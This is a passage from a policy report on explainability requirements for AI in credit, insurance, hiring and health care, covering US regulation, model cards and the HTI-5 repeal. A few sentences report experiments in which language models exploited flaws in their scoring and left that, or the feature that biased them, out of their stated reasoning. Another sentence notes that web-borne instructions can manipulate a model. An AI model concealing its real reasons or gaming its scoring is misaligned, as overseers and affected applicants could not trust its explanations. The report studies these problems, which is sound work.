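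Withdrawing the two circulars did not change lenders' legal duties. By their own terms, both were general statements of policy that imposed no legal requirements, and ECOA, Regulation B and the commentary still require specific and accurate reasons. Consumer lawyers also continue to draw on the withdrawn texts, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has published advice on using them in litigation.

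The footnote on validation is a real loss, though, because the commentary contains nothing like it. A lender can be punished under the surviving rules for sending wrong reasons, but it complies if its untested software happens to find the right ones. That weakens the argument that lenders still have an implied duty to validate because they cannot otherwise know whether their letters are accurate. An applicant who receives four short phrases has little chance of telling whether the reasons are right.

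A lender can check its software's explanations by changing the inputs that the software lists as drivers of a refusal and comparing the effect on the predicted risk with the effect of changing randomly chosen inputs. This is a fairly weak test, because software could pass it by listing the fifth to eighth most important inputs, and a refusal letter based on those would omit the principal reasons. A stricter test would also check whether any unlisted input has a larger effect.

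### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars, Massachusetts settled a case against Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The case was based partly on allegations that Earnest gave refused applicants inaccurate reasons. Earnest denied the state's allegations.

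The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, describes how the notices allegedly went wrong. Employees who refused an application by hand chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Versions of that menu lacked some of the educational variables that Earnest's models used, which included the applicant's type of degree, her school's rank and the school's average loan default rate. If the actual reason was missing, the employee picked another one. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. When it failed to produce a specific reason, an employee with no insight into the scoring model had to work out why that model had refused the application.

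The menu of reasons leaves out an important variable, the average default rate at a borrower's institution. The Attorney General alleged that Earnest's use of this variable, which ended in September 2017, penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. An applicant who learned that her college had lowered her score might have suspected this kind of problem, but a substitute reason from the menu would have given her no cause to.

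None of these alleged failures depends on the accuracy of SHAP or any other attribution method. Even with a perfectly faithful attribution, Earnest's employees would have had to choose from a menu that lacked the right reason. A bank that wants to show that its notices are accurate should therefore check every step from the model to the letter, including the menu. The case doesn't establish how a court would treat a lender that relied in good faith on a poor approximation.

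Earnest agreed to test its models for discrimination every year and to keep an inventory of them, with their parameters and the dates each was in use. It must also keep the inputs and the model's prediction for each application. With these records, an investigator could rerun an old decision on the model used at the time and compare the result with the letter sent to the applicant, who could not run this check herself.

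Massachusetts brought the case under its own consumer protection law and treated the alleged ECOA violations as violations of that law. Other states can also supplement federal enforcement. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that a Colorado law taking effect on 1 January 2027 will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. Banks will also have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes. This complements the federal notice, because a list of 87 inputs would not tell an applicant which ones mattered, but she might notice that the bank had her income wrong.

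### What bank supervisors ask for

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk that US bank supervisors used for the next fifteen years. The agencies asked banks to validate each model by having people who had not built it check whether its design made sense, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. The guiding principle was "effective challenge", or critical analysis by people who understand the model, have no stake in defending it and have enough influence to get it changed.

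A validator at the bank that purchased its credit model might notice that some applicants' scores fall when their incomes rise. The vendor might respond with a SHAP chart that attributes the drop to an interaction with debt. An effective challenger would then vary income and debt in a sample of files, watch the score, and check the repayment records to see whether the pattern is real. The 2011 guidance, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note, similarly allowed banks without full information about a purchased model to rely more on sensitivity analysis and on benchmarking against other models, both of which need only black-box access.

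In 2021, the OCC gave further guidance on AI in its handbook for examiners. Where a model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, the handbook called for a decision on whether the model's level of explainability suited its use. It also told examiners to assess whether banks considered explainability when rating their models' risk.

On 17 April 2026, the agencies replaced the 2011 guidance and the OCC rescinded the handbook booklet. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. According to the OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance retains validation, including checks of conceptual soundness and outcomes, and covers vendor products. The OCC expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI (systems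 that act with some independence) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism".

The last point is a big change. According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law. The new guidance still covers credit models built from boosted trees, since they apply statistical methods to produce a quantitative estimate. But an examiner who finds that a bank never tested its SHAP values can no longer criticise it merely for departing from the guidance. Examiners can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice, so she would need to connect the omission to something like inaccurate adverse action notices, which violate ECOA whatever the guidance recommends.

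The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance, saying it made room for responsible innovation. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, accepts that the 2011 framework suited language models badly but objects that the agencies offered nothing in its place for them. It predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they challenge these models, and that banks will have to devise their own answers. This seems right for credit decisions, because the legal duty to give reasons applies whether a lender uses a language model or a scorecard.

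Regulators have since closed some of the gap. In September 2026, state bank regulators set out how their examiners may assess AI, including generative AI (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026). The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the Trump administration's term for AI of all kinds.

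The OCC framework covers credit decisions. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it lists explainability among the factors a bank may consider when classifying the risk of a use, along with the consequences of a wrong decision and how easily it can be reversed. The framework also states that complexity and opacity can make an outcome harder to explain, and that AI does not change banks' legal obligations. It now gives examiners a reason to ask about explanations, but it sets no expectations or enforceable standards for banks, which still largely decide how to answer.

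### Explainability that the rules only imply

Other countries' rules for financial models are often just as indirect. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six guidelines on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US, including the two American texts that have since been rescinded. Only a couple mentioned explainability explicitly, while in the rest it was implicit in other duties. For example, a board can hardly question a model that nobody can explain to it, and a validator can't judge whether a design is sound without some idea of how the model uses its inputs.

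Indirect duties leave much room for interpretation, especially for purchased models. Third-party models that a firm does not fully understand are unfit for use under the Emirati rules, while the Japanese rules allow validation based on the best information available. A bank might therefore fail under the Emirati rules and pass under the Japanese ones with the same boosted trees and vendor documents.

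The paper also points out that, ironically, rules that scale with risk require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. Such models tend to get higher risk ratings, which bring more demanding validation.

Some rules require the wrong property. Banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need must show that the results are "plausible and intuitive". Dutch supervisors have observed that AI can produce unintuitive results that estimate credit exposure better than traditional models do. The rule gives banks an incentive to present whichever explanation sounds sensible, which may not be the one closest to what the model computed.

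In a 2025 paper summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests that supervisors could allow complex AI systems provided the insurer also uses tools such as Shapley values or LIME. It wants insurers to recognise the limitations of these tools and to consider simpler models where the risks are high or the tools inadequate. If a highly complex system is still not explained well enough, insurers should add human oversight and other guardrails.

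A supervisor can check this condition quickly by asking whether the insurer has the software. But having SHAP doesn't make its output accurate. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that explanations can change drastically after small changes to the input, and that there is no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. An insurer could install SHAP, file the charts and meet the literal condition without learning anything reliable about its model. The condition would be more useful if the insurer also had to report how often the explanations passed a test, such as changing the top-ranked inputs and checking that the price moved as predicted.

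The same association gives an example of what a customer might read: "driving history (40% impact), vehicle type (30% impact) and location (20% impact)". A customer cannot tell from these percentages whether her location raised or lowered her premium, and they give her no way to check the figures.

### Trading explainability for performance

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also propose letting financial firms use some complex models that fall short of explainability standards, provided that these perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the supervisor would consider how risky the use is. A bank could show that its model performs better by comparing it with simpler challenger models on the same task under a range of conditions.

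In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as frequent tests (possibly by third parties) of whether the outputs stay stable, continuous monitoring, human oversight and automatic shutdown in extreme situations. For uses that could seriously harm customers or the bank, it would have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly. Where a model determines how much capital the bank must hold, supervisors could restrict it to certain types of exposure or set a stricter minimum on the result.

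The argument for allowing models that are hard to explain is that banning them also does harm. If a complex model predicts defaults much better, a bank that must use a worse one will make more bad loans and turn away more people who would have repaid. Medicine and engineering also rely on treatments and methods that work before anyone fully understands why. For a supervisor mainly concerned with losses, good evidence that a model predicts well may be a reasonable substitute for a detailed account of how it works.

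It is unclear how many credit models would qualify for a waiver. In the Lending Club comparison described earlier, a readable model did slightly better than boosted trees, so a bank with similar data would have no case for one. A bank with data like the Taiwanese set, where boosted trees had a larger lead over logistic regression, might have a case if more flexible readable models also fell short. Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute have also cautioned that complex models do not always predict better.

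The safeguards also protect the bank better than they protect the applicant. Stability tests can show that the model would refuse her again, and monitoring can show that people with her score often default. She can't learn from either why her score was low, and a discriminatory model can still be stable. In the US, a bank with a waiver from its supervisor would still have to comply with ECOA, which has no exception for models that perform well. The proposal makes most sense for uses where the bank owes nobody outside it an individual reason, such as forecasting total losses on a portfolio.

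### Language models in credit decisions

In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Guo, Wu and Yiu compare six regulatory frameworks and argue that current explanation methods cannot meet financial regulators' requirements when a bank builds a system on a large language model. They call the present situation "regulatory compliance theater". In their view, either interpretability research must advance fundamentally or regulators should limit deployment to what current methods can explain.

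Part of their argument concerns the amount of computation. A language model's inputs are tokens, and a loan file of only 500 tokens has $2^{500}$ groups of tokens, or roughly 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, too many to compute exact SHAP values. But SHAP software already uses approximations for models with far fewer inputs, so the question is how accurate an approximation lenders can get. Good approximations are harder to get for language models because the fast shortcuts that work for trees do not carry over. Even accurate values would assign shares to pieces of words, and the lender would still have to decide which pieces add up to a reason such as "income".

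LIME's ranking of the inputs varies significantly between runs on the same case, so an applicant's principal reason for refusal could depend on which run the bank used. The models' own written explanations were no more reliable in the reported experiments. Only 1 of 426 biased outputs mentioned the feature that had biased it. When models had learned to exploit flaws in their scoring, their explanations mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

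The rate of acknowledgement varied widely between models in Young's tests, so those last two figures don't apply to language models in general. But even his best model's rate of 89.9% would be poor for a lender. If one letter in ten omitted a principal reason, a bank that refused 10,000 people would send about 1,000 defective notices.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe a further difficulty with language models, which usually choose each word partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. A bank might refuse an applicant on one run and accept her on the next, and an explanation drawn from her file alone could not account for the difference. Banks can reduce the randomness through their settings, and the proposed stability tests would show how much remains. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that limited explainability may confine language models to low-risk activities,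 so their view of these models is closer to Guo and colleagues' than their general proposal implies.

The counterarguments that Guo and colleagues consider include hybrid systems, which combine a language model with something easier to explain. For instance, a language model could extract an applicant's income and debts from her payslips and bank statements, and an ordinary scorecard could then make the decision. The bank could take the reasons for a refusal directly from the scorecard. But if the language model misread a payslip, the refusal letter would accurately give "income" as the reason for the decision even though the income figure was wrong. To catch that error, the applicant would need to see the figure, as Colorado's law will require from January.

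## What do model cards say about explainability?

A bank choosing a credit model has to rely at first on the vendor's documentation, which is usually a model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted developers to publish a one- or two-page record with every model they released. The template's nine sections cover topics such as who built the model, what it is for, which data went into it, and how well it performs for different groups of people.

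None of the nine sections in the model card template is about explanations. Mitchell and colleagues list interpretability methods as optional additions, and the template has no field for how accurate an explanation is. They mainly wanted companies to publish test results broken down by group, because systematic errors in face recognition and other commercial systems had come to light only after release. One of their sample cards covers a classifier that scores how toxic an online comment is. Its first version performed poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a reader could see this in the test results without knowing how the network computed its scores.

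The template is still in use. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) chose it as their standard layout in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* because recent studies had widely adopted it. They added only two sections, on how to use a model and what hardware it needs.

AI laboratories have moved from model cards to system cards, which *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a more comprehensive successor. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documentation of five leading models and found large differences in emphasis. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests, while Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 also covered interpretability studies.

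### How many cards cover explainability

The largest study of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), did not measure how many had a section on explainability. It covered 32,111 cards that were on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models, in October 2022. The study used software to search each card for keywords that indicated particular sections. It found a training section in 74.3% of cards, a limitations section in 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%.

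Mamirov and colleagues rated 100 Hugging Face model cards on 11 topics, marking each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. Interpretability was absent from over 80% and detailed in fewer than 20%, the worst result for any topic. The researchers then proposed a scoring scheme that gives the most weight to safety tests and critical risks, but it has no item for interpretability, so a developer could get full marks without mentioning it.

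*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) checked ten model cards against 43 requirements drawn from 26 sets of ethical guidelines and several other sources. Five of the cards came from a group that earlier studies had praised, and five from models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. None of the ten met either of the two requirements on explainability, which were to explain how and for whom the model generates explanations, and to explain how the developers tested the quality of those explanations.

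The sample was only ten cards, and one researcher did most of the final coding. The result is still compatible with the larger study. If a fifth of all cards covered the subject, a random sample of ten would contain no cards that covered it about one time in nine.

By the researchers' count, 21 of the 26 guidelines called for explanations, but none called for an account of how they were tested. Only two documentation templates did, IBM's fact sheets and a specialised "explainability fact sheet" from the University of Bristol. A developer could therefore follow the typical guideline to the letter without providing evidence that the explanations are right.

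The gap may exist partly because people disagree about what such a section should contain. Partnership on AI's *Research Themes on Documentation for Transparency* cites the view that interpretability has no agreed meaning, and accepts after-the-fact explanations of opaque models instead.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index grades companies rather than individual model cards. The average score in its December 2025 edition was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had changed what they measured. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The index awards points for disclosure item by item. In Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, for example, Amazon received no point for the item on how people learn that a company trains its model on their usage data. A high total shows that a company discloses a lot, but not that its explanations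 are accurate.

### Three documents read closely

Companies that do write about explainability mean very different things by it. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, publishes an "explainability subcard" for its language model Nemotron-3-Ultra. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, covers explainability in *Amazon Textract AnalyzeID*, a service card for software that reads identity documents. HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* covers software that scores job interviews. The statements in these documents may describe what a system is for or how it works, or make a testable claim about faithfulness.

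| Document | Statement about explainability | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | The model is for text generation, reasoning and chat | Purpose |
| NVIDIA | The model predicts the next word or token | Method, in general terms |
| AWS | Every extracted field comes with a confidence score | Method |
| AWS | The name of a field gives insight into its content | Too vague to test |
| HireVue | Model features correlate with expert ratings at 0.69 | Testable, but about agreement with people |
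| HireVue | Deleting sentences shows which ones affect the score | Method |
| HireVue | The results match the scale that human raters used | Testable in principle, but without a figure |

NVIDIA's explainability subcard has twelve fields, most of which could appear anywhere in a model card. They include the licence, the names of three performance metrics without any results, and a useful warning that malicious instructions on a website can manipulate the model. According to the field on how the model works, the model generates text by "predicting the next word or token based on the context provided", using self-attention layers. This is incomplete even as a general description, because it leaves out Mamba2, a different architecture that the subcard says the model combines with a transformer.

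The same sentence appears in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-BF16* and in the subcard for a third NVIDIA model, which turns images into text. A buyer couldn't use it to tell the three models apart, let alone to find out why one of them gave a particular answer.

AWS's explainability entry is two sentences long. It says that customers get a confidence score for each field and that "the predicted key provides insight into the prediction for the value." The key is the name of a field, such as "Date of Issue", and the value is the date itself. If the software misreads 2018 as 2013, the customer can see the confidence score and that the software treated the figure as the date of issue. This may be enough to send the document to an employee for checking, but it doesn't explain why the software misread the year.

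The card's glossary defines explainability as "understanding and evaluating system outputs", and a confidence score fits that definition. AWS could have made the score testable by reporting how often fields with, say, 95% confidence are correct. The format has room for such figures, since the card's fairness entry reports that on one internal dataset, a combined measure of accuracy and completeness was at least 95% for every US state.

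*Amazon Nova 2 Lite*, a newer card from AWS (December 2025), is more open about what customers can't see. It discloses that AWS redacts the language model's step-by-step reasoning, although customers pay for it, and advises those who need the reasoning for debugging or auditing to consider the redaction carefully. In Young's experiment, written reasoning often left out the hint that had changed the answer. Customers therefore lose less than they might think, though an auditor would still want to see the reasoning.

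HireVue's document is by far the most informative of the three. The company wrote it with a consultancy, a law firm and a barrister, partly to help employers meet their duties under European data protection law. The software transcribes a candidate's answer, a language model turns the text into 768 numbers, and a second model converts those numbers into a score for a competency such as adaptability. HireVue trained the system on ratings by human experts, who used a five-level scale from "novice" to "expert".

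The section on explainability begins with the correlation between these scores and the expert ratings, which is 0.69 on average across 99,411 rated responses. (A correlation of 1 would be perfect. At 0.69, each measure accounts for about 48% of the variation in the other.) It then concludes that explaining a score is "essentially a task of describing the Competency being measured" and the candidate's level. But telling a candidate that her adaptability is low only puts her score into words, without explaining why she received it. The correlation doesn't explain this either. If experts tended to prefer longer answers, for instance, a model could agree with them fairly well by rewarding length.

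HireVue also describes a real test. Its staff delete individual sentences or phrases from answers, measure how the score changes, and look for patterns in the ones that matter most. For adaptability, these included "handle change very easily" and "deal with challenges". If $s(A)$ is the score for answer $A$, the effect of sentence $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = s(A) - s(A \text{ without } i)$$

Deleting one sentence at a time measures the model's actual behaviour, but it can miss the effect of sentences that provide the same evidence. Suppose a candidate gives two examples of helping a colleague, in separate sentences, and the model gives her 4 points if it finds at least one example and 2 points if it finds none. Deleting either sentence leaves the score at 4, so neither appears to have an effect, although deleting both would lower it to 2. The Shapley rule would give each sentence 1 point.

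HireVue concludes from these tests that its models are "well-aligned" with the raters' scale. The section doesn't report how many answers the staff tested, how often the influential phrases matched the scale, or what would have counted as a failure. A testable claim about faithfulness might be that in 95% of 1,000 new interviews, deleting the three highest-ranked sentences lowered the score more than deleting three random ones.

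HireVue's statement does include a claim about how the model works, although it appears under design rather than explainability. The company writes that the software scores only a candidate's words and ignores facial expressions and tone of voice. An outsider could test this by having an actor give the same answer cheerfully and then gloomily. If the transcripts match, the scores should too.

Outside review adds little support to HireVue's explainability claims. HireVue (2022) announced that the UK's data protection regulator had reviewed the first version of its explainability statement, but reviewing a document need not involve testing the software. The 2025 version lists four kinds of external audit, covering the technology and its fairness, the psychological measurements, the company's procedures, and its methods for measuring bias, but reports no findings from them on whether the explanations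 match the model.

### Cards that language models write

Software, rather than someone who knows the model, may write the explainability section of a model card. *How to Automate AI Model Documentation with the NVIDIA MCG Toolkit* describes NVIDIA software that drafts a complete card, usually in about a minute. The program collects a model's code, configuration files and documentation, and a language model extracts the answers and fills in the fields. The finished card includes an explainability subcard.

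In the company's tests on public models, the toolkit filled in 91% of fields, and 76% of the completed fields were correct. When the testers removed the documentation, leaving only the code, the toolkit filled in 61%. Accuracy was then 28%, by a stricter measure that counted only fields the testers could verify. The toolkit marks information it can't find as missing, which helps reviewers of the draft.

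Toma and colleagues had a language model write cards for 48 popular models and found that 54% of the cards were entirely correct. Most of the others contained only minor errors. The results depended heavily on whether a research paper about the model being described was available.

These tests compare the card with existing documents about the model. If the developer's paper wrongly describes the model as interpretable, a card that repeats the mistake counts as correct. Researchers in this field, including Zhang and colleagues, use the word "faithfulness" for agreement with the source documents. A buyer who reads that a generated card is highly faithful could easily think that it describes the model accurately.

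### The case for cards as information

Mitchell and colleagues, who invented model cards, recommended them as one tool among several, alongside audits by outsiders, and did not offer them as proof. They wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on "the integrity of the creator(s)", and they doubted that standards could prevent misleading cards in the near future. AWS (2022) likewise introduced its service cards as a single place for customers to find intended uses, limitations and deployment advice. Given these aims, it is unfair to fault a card for not proving that an explanation is faithful.

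Tarafdar, Rets and colleagues (2025) studied how HireVue handled demands for transparency, in a paper that two of the company's staff co-wrote. They recommend that software companies be open about how they design and develop their products, how the organisation works and what clients and regulators need, instead of focusing on opening the "black box" of the algorithm. This makes sense for an employer, which probably benefits more from knowing how the raters worked and how scores differ between groups than from a list of influential phrases.

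The defence works well for a card that describes a model's purpose and test results. It is less convincing when a company puts general information under the heading "explainability", because that heading suggests the card will explain why the system produces its outputs. Mitchell and colleagues themselves hoped that people affected by a model could use its card to understand how it works and to pursue remedies, but a statement that the model predicts the next token is of little use to a rejected candidate.

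### What buyers do with them

According to NVIDIA, procurement teams and risk assessors rely on model cards to judge whether a model suits a purpose and to compare vendors. There is also some evidence that cards affect which models people choose. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards, taking about 40 minutes each, for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. They compared downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards with those of 92 similar models, and found that the cards were associated with a moderate rise in downloads.

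Comparing vendors by their model cards is difficult. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the documents they studied, and usage information alone appeared under 97 of them. A bank might search two vendors' cards for "explainability" and find a confidence score in one and a deletion test in the other. Both vendors would pass if the bank's purchasing form only required them to document explainability.

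Governments have built model cards into their own procedures. Virginia state agencies that develop AI models attach a form to their entries in the state's AI registry. Virginia ODGA titles this form both *AI Explainability Template* and "AI Model Card", apparently treating the two as the same thing. Its fields include intended use, human review, data sources, accuracy and fairness results.

At the federal level, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum on purchases of large language models, M-26-04, in December 2025. It tells agencies to obtain certain documents from vendors, including an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card. The memorandum implements an executive order against ideological bias in AI, so its main concern is whether models are truthful and neutral. A vendor could probably satisfy the request for a card with one that contains no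 explanation of any output. (Federal health rules went further and required something like a model card for certain clinical software.)

A buyer can use the general description in a model card to decide what to ask the vendor. The bank could ask which model version the explanations describe, how the vendor tested them and how often they failed. It could then write the answers into the contract, which would make them enforceable.

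### False statements to customers

Under US law, a vendor can be liable for falsely claiming that its model is explainable, though the law doesn't generally require vendors to make that claim. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, even if the company didn't intend to. Companies also need a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. Only the FTC can enforce the Act, but states have similar laws, and a business customer may be able to sue for misrepresentation or breach of contract.

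These rules affect the three kinds of statement differently. A vendor runs little risk by writing that a language model predicts the next token, because that is true. The phrase "provides insight" is too vague for anyone to prove false. But a vendor that wrote that its charts identify the true reason for a refusal 95% of the time would need tests to support the figure. The law therefore gives companies some reason to keep their explainability claims vague, unless customers insist on more specific ones.

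Authorities have acted against specific claims about AI. In December 2024, the FTC announced a settlement with IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias, allegedly without adequate evidence. Three months earlier, Texas had settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records. The state alleged that the company's published error rates were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed that if it uses such figures in its marketing, it will disclose what they mean and how it calculates them. A similar disclosure requirement would suit explainability claims.

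Both cases concerned how well a product performs, not whether an explanation was faithful. In 2019 the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center raised a more relevant issue when it complained to the FTC about HireVue's opaque algorithms, but a complaint only asks the agency to act. The Earnest settlement is more relevant still, because Massachusetts used its consumer protection law partly against allegedly inaccurate reasons for refusing loans. However, those reasons were in letters to applicants, and the parties settled before any court had to decide what makes an explanation false.

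## What happened when US health rules relied on model cards and reviewable reasons?

American health regulators have twice accepted explanation or documentation in place of prior review. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a medical device if the clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. A 2024 rule called HTI-1 required developers of certified health-record software to supply a model card for predictive tools. The exemption remains in force, but the government has repealed the model card requirement, effective 28 December 2026.

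### The exemption for advice that clinicians can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US and reviews many of them before sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns from other measuring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
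3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

Only the fourth condition concerns explanation. Software that looks for a stroke in a brain scan fails the first condition, no matter how well its output is explained.

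A typical exempt program warns of drug interactions. If a doctor prescribes an antibiotic to a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin, the program warns the doctor that the combination can cause bleeding and cites the drug's label. The doctor can read the label, check the patient's medication list and decide whether the warning applies. The FDA's examples of software that counts as a device include programs that search a patient's data for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and raise an alarm. A doctor who has to respond to the alarm within minutes has little time to review the reasons for it.

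The FDA's guidance on the exemption, revised in January 2026, recommends that developers describe the algorithm's logic in plain language, along with the data and studies behind it. It also recommends that the software show the clinician the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected inputs. The FDA had previously wanted exempt software to offer several options. The main change in 2026 was that it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions.

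The "basis" of a recommendation can mean the medical evidence that justifies it or the computation that produced it. With the warfarin warning, the doctor can check the evidence herself, so it hardly matters to her how the program found it. Faithfulness matters much more when a model combines eighty facts about a patient into a risk of 40% and presents a SHAP chart as its basis. If the chart attributes the risk to poor kidney function, the doctor can confirm that the patient's kidneys are failing. But she can't use a label or textbook to check whether 40% is right, or whether kidney function is what raised the model's estimate. The exemption makes good sense for software like the warfarin warning but is much harder to defend for software like the risk model.

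A developer also decides for itself whether its product is exempt from device regulation. If it thinks so, it doesn't have to file anything with the FDA, though the FDA can disagree later. Developers therefore have a strong reason to claim their products are explainable, since the claim can take a product out of device regulation altogether. The law requires no test of whether the explanation matches the model.

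Products that remain devices don't necessarily have to explain their outputs either. In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published nonbinding joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles cover a device's intended use, development, performance and limits. They also cover how it reaches its outputs, but only where that information is available and easily understood. This qualification is reasonable, since a bad explanation may be worse than none, but it means that developers whose models are hardest to understand are expected to explain the least.

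### What was on the HTI-1 card

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification programme for health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. ONC published its HTI-1 rule in the Federal Register in January 2024. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), the rule contained the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

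From January 2025, developers of certified software had to provide 31 "source attributes", in nine groups, for each predictive tool they supplied as part of it, such as a sepsis alert or a readmission risk score.

| Group | Attributes | What the developer had to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer, funder, and what the tool's output is |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users, and the tool's role in decisions |
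| Cautions | 2 | Uses to avoid, known risks and limits |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Training data, and whether the tool uses inputs such as race, sex or age |
| Fairness in development | 2 | Steps taken to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool on outside data, where and on which patients |
| Performance | 5 | Measures of validity and fairness, and studies of outcomes |
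| Maintenance | 4 | How someone monitors validity and fairness in use |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects problems |

Only the attributes on outputs and inputs came close to explanation, and they described the tool as a whole. A nurse could learn from the card that a readmission score is a prediction and that it uses the patient's age, but not why one patient scored 40%. No attribute covered whether the tool could explain its outputs or how accurate such explanations were. The original template by Mitchell and colleagues had the same gap.

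The list still required more than most model cards contain, particularly on external validation. But it set no minimum level of performance, and developers could state that they had no external validation information available. A hospital reading that would at least learn that it had to test the tool itself.

Developers also had to manage the risks of their predictive tools and publish a summary of how they did it. Many commenters on the draft rule worried that it would expose their trade secrets. ONC replied that it saw no new risks to proprietary information, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach*. ONC was still promoting the requirement in December 2024, just before it took effect. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) advised clinicians to tell their managers and software developers, "show me the source attributes!"

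### From proposal to repeal

A year later, the same office proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would "fully remove" the model card requirements, according to ONC's fact sheet *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. HHS (2025) announced the proposal on 22 December 2025 as part of President Trump's deregulation programme. It would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revised seven, including the one that required model cards.

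The government argued that nobody had shown the cards to be clinically useful. Its proposal said there was "no publicly available evidence" that the transparency requirements had improved patient care, for example by leading hospitals to remove deficient algorithms or test algorithms on local data (Healthcare Dive, 2025). The law firm Reed Smith's summary, *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, adds that the change suited the White House's general policy of deregulating AI.

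The lack of evidence proves little, because the requirement had applied for less than twelve months. In that time, a hospital would have had to read the cards, change a decision and publish an account of it. Hospitals that turn down a weak product have no particular reason to tell the public. The government's point does somewhat weaken claims that the cards worked, since the people making those claims can't show it either.

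ONC released the final HTI-5 rule on 26 October 2026. According to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, the rule appeared in the Federal Register two days later and generally takes effect on 28 December. It removes only 14 criteria instead of 34, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. But it still removes the model card requirement, so developers will no longer have to display the attributes or keep them up to date. ONC also dropped the risk-management duties, including certification audits of how developers monitor "model drift", the gradual loss of accuracy as patients or practices change, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

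The savings in that title cover the whole rule, so they don't show what the model cards cost. HHS had estimated almost the same total, $1.53 billion, for the much larger set of cuts in the proposal.

### Replies from hospitals, clinicians and vendors

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a blog about AI in health care, reports that a large majority of those who commented on the model card opposed its removal. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but gave three reasons for going ahead: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination.

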